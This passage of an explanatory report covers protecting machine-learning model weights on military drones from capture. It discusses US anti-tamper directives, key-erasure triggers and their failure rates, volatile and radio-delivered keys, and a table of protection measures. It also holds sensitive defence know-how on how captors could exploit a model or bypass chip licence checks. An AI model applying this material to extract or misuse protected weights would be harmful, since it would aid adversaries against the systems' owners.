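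All three masked designs run small or simplified networks on custom circuits. On a commercial chip, the drone's maker can mask only the software, and the chip may combine the shares in places the maker does not control. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) addresses this problem for Google's Edge TPU. Masking a full recogniser on a Jetson would at least double the multiplications and probably drain the battery faster, but there is no public measurement of the overhead.

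### American anti-tamper rules

The Pentagon does not expect protections on captured equipment to last for ever. Its directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015, last changed in December 2020) defines anti-tamper as engineering meant to "prevent or delay" exploitation of critical program information. The purpose is to make it harder for an enemy to develop countermeasures, acquire the technology or alter the system. The directive applies to exported weapons and urgent purchases as well as ordinary programmes.

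Critical program information means the elements of a weapon that give American forces a technical advantage and whose loss would weaken that advantage. The Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015) says these may include software algorithms and specific hardware, on the weapon itself or on its training and maintenance equipment. The definition doesn't mention model weights, but those of a recogniser that finds launchers better than an enemy's could qualify. Officials decide separately whether the information is classified, so even unclassified weights might need anti-tamper protection.

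How much protection a programme needs depends largely on how likely an adversary is to obtain the item (its exposure) and on the consequence of losing it, including the time and resources needed to regain the advantage. The programme records its measures in an anti-tamper plan, which must cover how it manages encryption keys, and specialists from outside the programme evaluate the result. *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, from DAU, the Pentagon's university for procurement staff, notes that programmes can get the plan's format only through a restricted site.

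A model on a launcher drone flown in large numbers is almost certain to be exposed. This does less harm if the army can replace the model in a week, as the Navy says it can for mine hunting. The rules require cost-effective protection, so a programme could reasonably spend little on tamper-resistant parts for each drone and keep the most valuable weights off it. That judgement changes if the weights might reveal the Secret photographs, because updating the model would not make them secret again.

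### Erasing the model

The directive's aims include detecting and responding to exploitation. This could cover a device that destroys its own secrets, although the directive's public text does not mention erasure. The fastest way to make encrypted weights useless is to destroy their key, which is only 32 bytes for a 256-bit key. Overwriting the weights is less reliable, because flash storage often writes new data to fresh cells and leaves the old data in place.

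The device needs a trigger to start erasure, such as a sensor in the case, a hard landing, a lost radio link, a position outside the planned area or an operator's command. Every trigger can fail. A crash may cut the power before the erasing circuit acts, unless the circuit has its own battery, and a jammed drone cannot receive a command. A trigger can also fire by mistake, since a rough landing on the army's own side looks much like a crash.

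Suppose an army flies 1,000 drone missions and the enemy captures ten of the drones intact. The trigger that erases a drone's key works in 95 per cent of captures and fires by mistake on 1 per cent of the other flights. About ten drones then lose their models unnecessarily, and the chance that at least one captured drone keeps its key is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A more sensitive trigger that works in 99 per cent of captures would cut that chance to about 10 per cent, but if it also fired by mistake on 5 per cent of the other flights, about 50 drones would lose their models unnecessarily. Engineers can reduce the harm from these mistakes by erasing only the secret additions and leaving a public model that still recognises ordinary vehicles.

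People cannot be relied on to destroy secret material before capture either. In April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan after a collision. Its crew tried to destroy the secret equipment and documents on board, partly with an axe and hot coffee, but some survived.

### Keeping the key elsewhere

A technician can load a drone's decryption key just before launch into memory that loses its contents without power. If the drone crashes and its battery fails, the captor finds encrypted weights but no key. Researchers at Princeton University showed in 2008 that ordinary memory chips keep their contents for a few seconds after losing power, and longer when cold, but a search party will rarely arrive in time. However, a brief power fault in flight also erases the key, and the drone then has to continue without its recogniser.

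The army can also send the key by radio once the drone reaches its search area. A key is small enough for even an underwater drone to receive. The acoustic modem in the earlier example would take hours to send a model but could send a 32-byte key in about a twentieth of a second. A mine-hunting drone could therefore carry several encrypted models and receive the key to only one. The link must work at the right moment, and an enemy may jam it.

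If all drones share a key, an enemy who captures one may be able to decrypt every update the army broadcasts. A safer method is to encrypt the new weights once and then encrypt their key separately for each drone. For 100 drones, this adds only a few kilobytes to the broadcast, and the army can stop sending keys to any drone it has lost. But a captured drone may pass as one still in service, and forged attestations like those in the TEE.fail experiment show that a central computer cannot always trust what a device reports about itself. The army needs other evidence that it still controls the drone, such as the drone's position and whether it has returned.

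An expiry date is hard to enforce because a captor may be able to stop or reset the drone's clock. Expiry works best when the drone needs a new key for each period, so that it has no key to open the model with once the period ends. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) studies a different control, AI chips that check for a valid licence before they work. It warns that a state with physical access might edit the circuits to skip the check or make the chip accept any licence. Skipping a check would not let a captor open an encrypted model without its key.

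### Prevention, delay or a smaller loss

The measures differ in what they achieve once an enemy has the drone.

| Measure | Main benefit | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage and verified start-up | Delay | A flaw in the signed software, or an attack on the chip that holds the key |
| Whole model in a trusted environment | Delay | Physical attacks and side channels |
| Secret layers in a trusted environment, public model outside | Delay and a smaller loss | The same attacks, but on fewer weights |
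| Disguised weights on the graphics processor | Little, on the evidence of 2026 | Comparison with the public model |
| Masking | Delay, possibly very long | Faults in the chip or its random numbers |
| Erasure | Prevention, when it works | A trigger that never fires |
| Key absent or expired | Prevention once the key is gone | Capture while the drone is still running |
| New model and keys at short intervals | A smaller loss | Secrets that stay valuable after the model is replaced |

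Encryption, trusted environments and masking stop a captor from copying the weights, but a captor who can start the drone can still use it for the camouflage tests described earlier. The captor can also still test whether particular data was used to train the model, which is called membership inference. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) ran models in a simulation of a newer Arm trusted environment and found that this reduced the success of membership inference by only 8.3 per cent on average.

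Erasing or withholding the key stops both copying and use. For the launcher drone, the strongest affordable combination is probably the Jetson's existing disk encryption and verified start-up, plus a key that the technician loads at launch and that is lost when the drone loses power. This would still fail if the enemy forced the drone down and kept it powered, so the army should not use the Secret photographs to train weights that it cannot risk losing.
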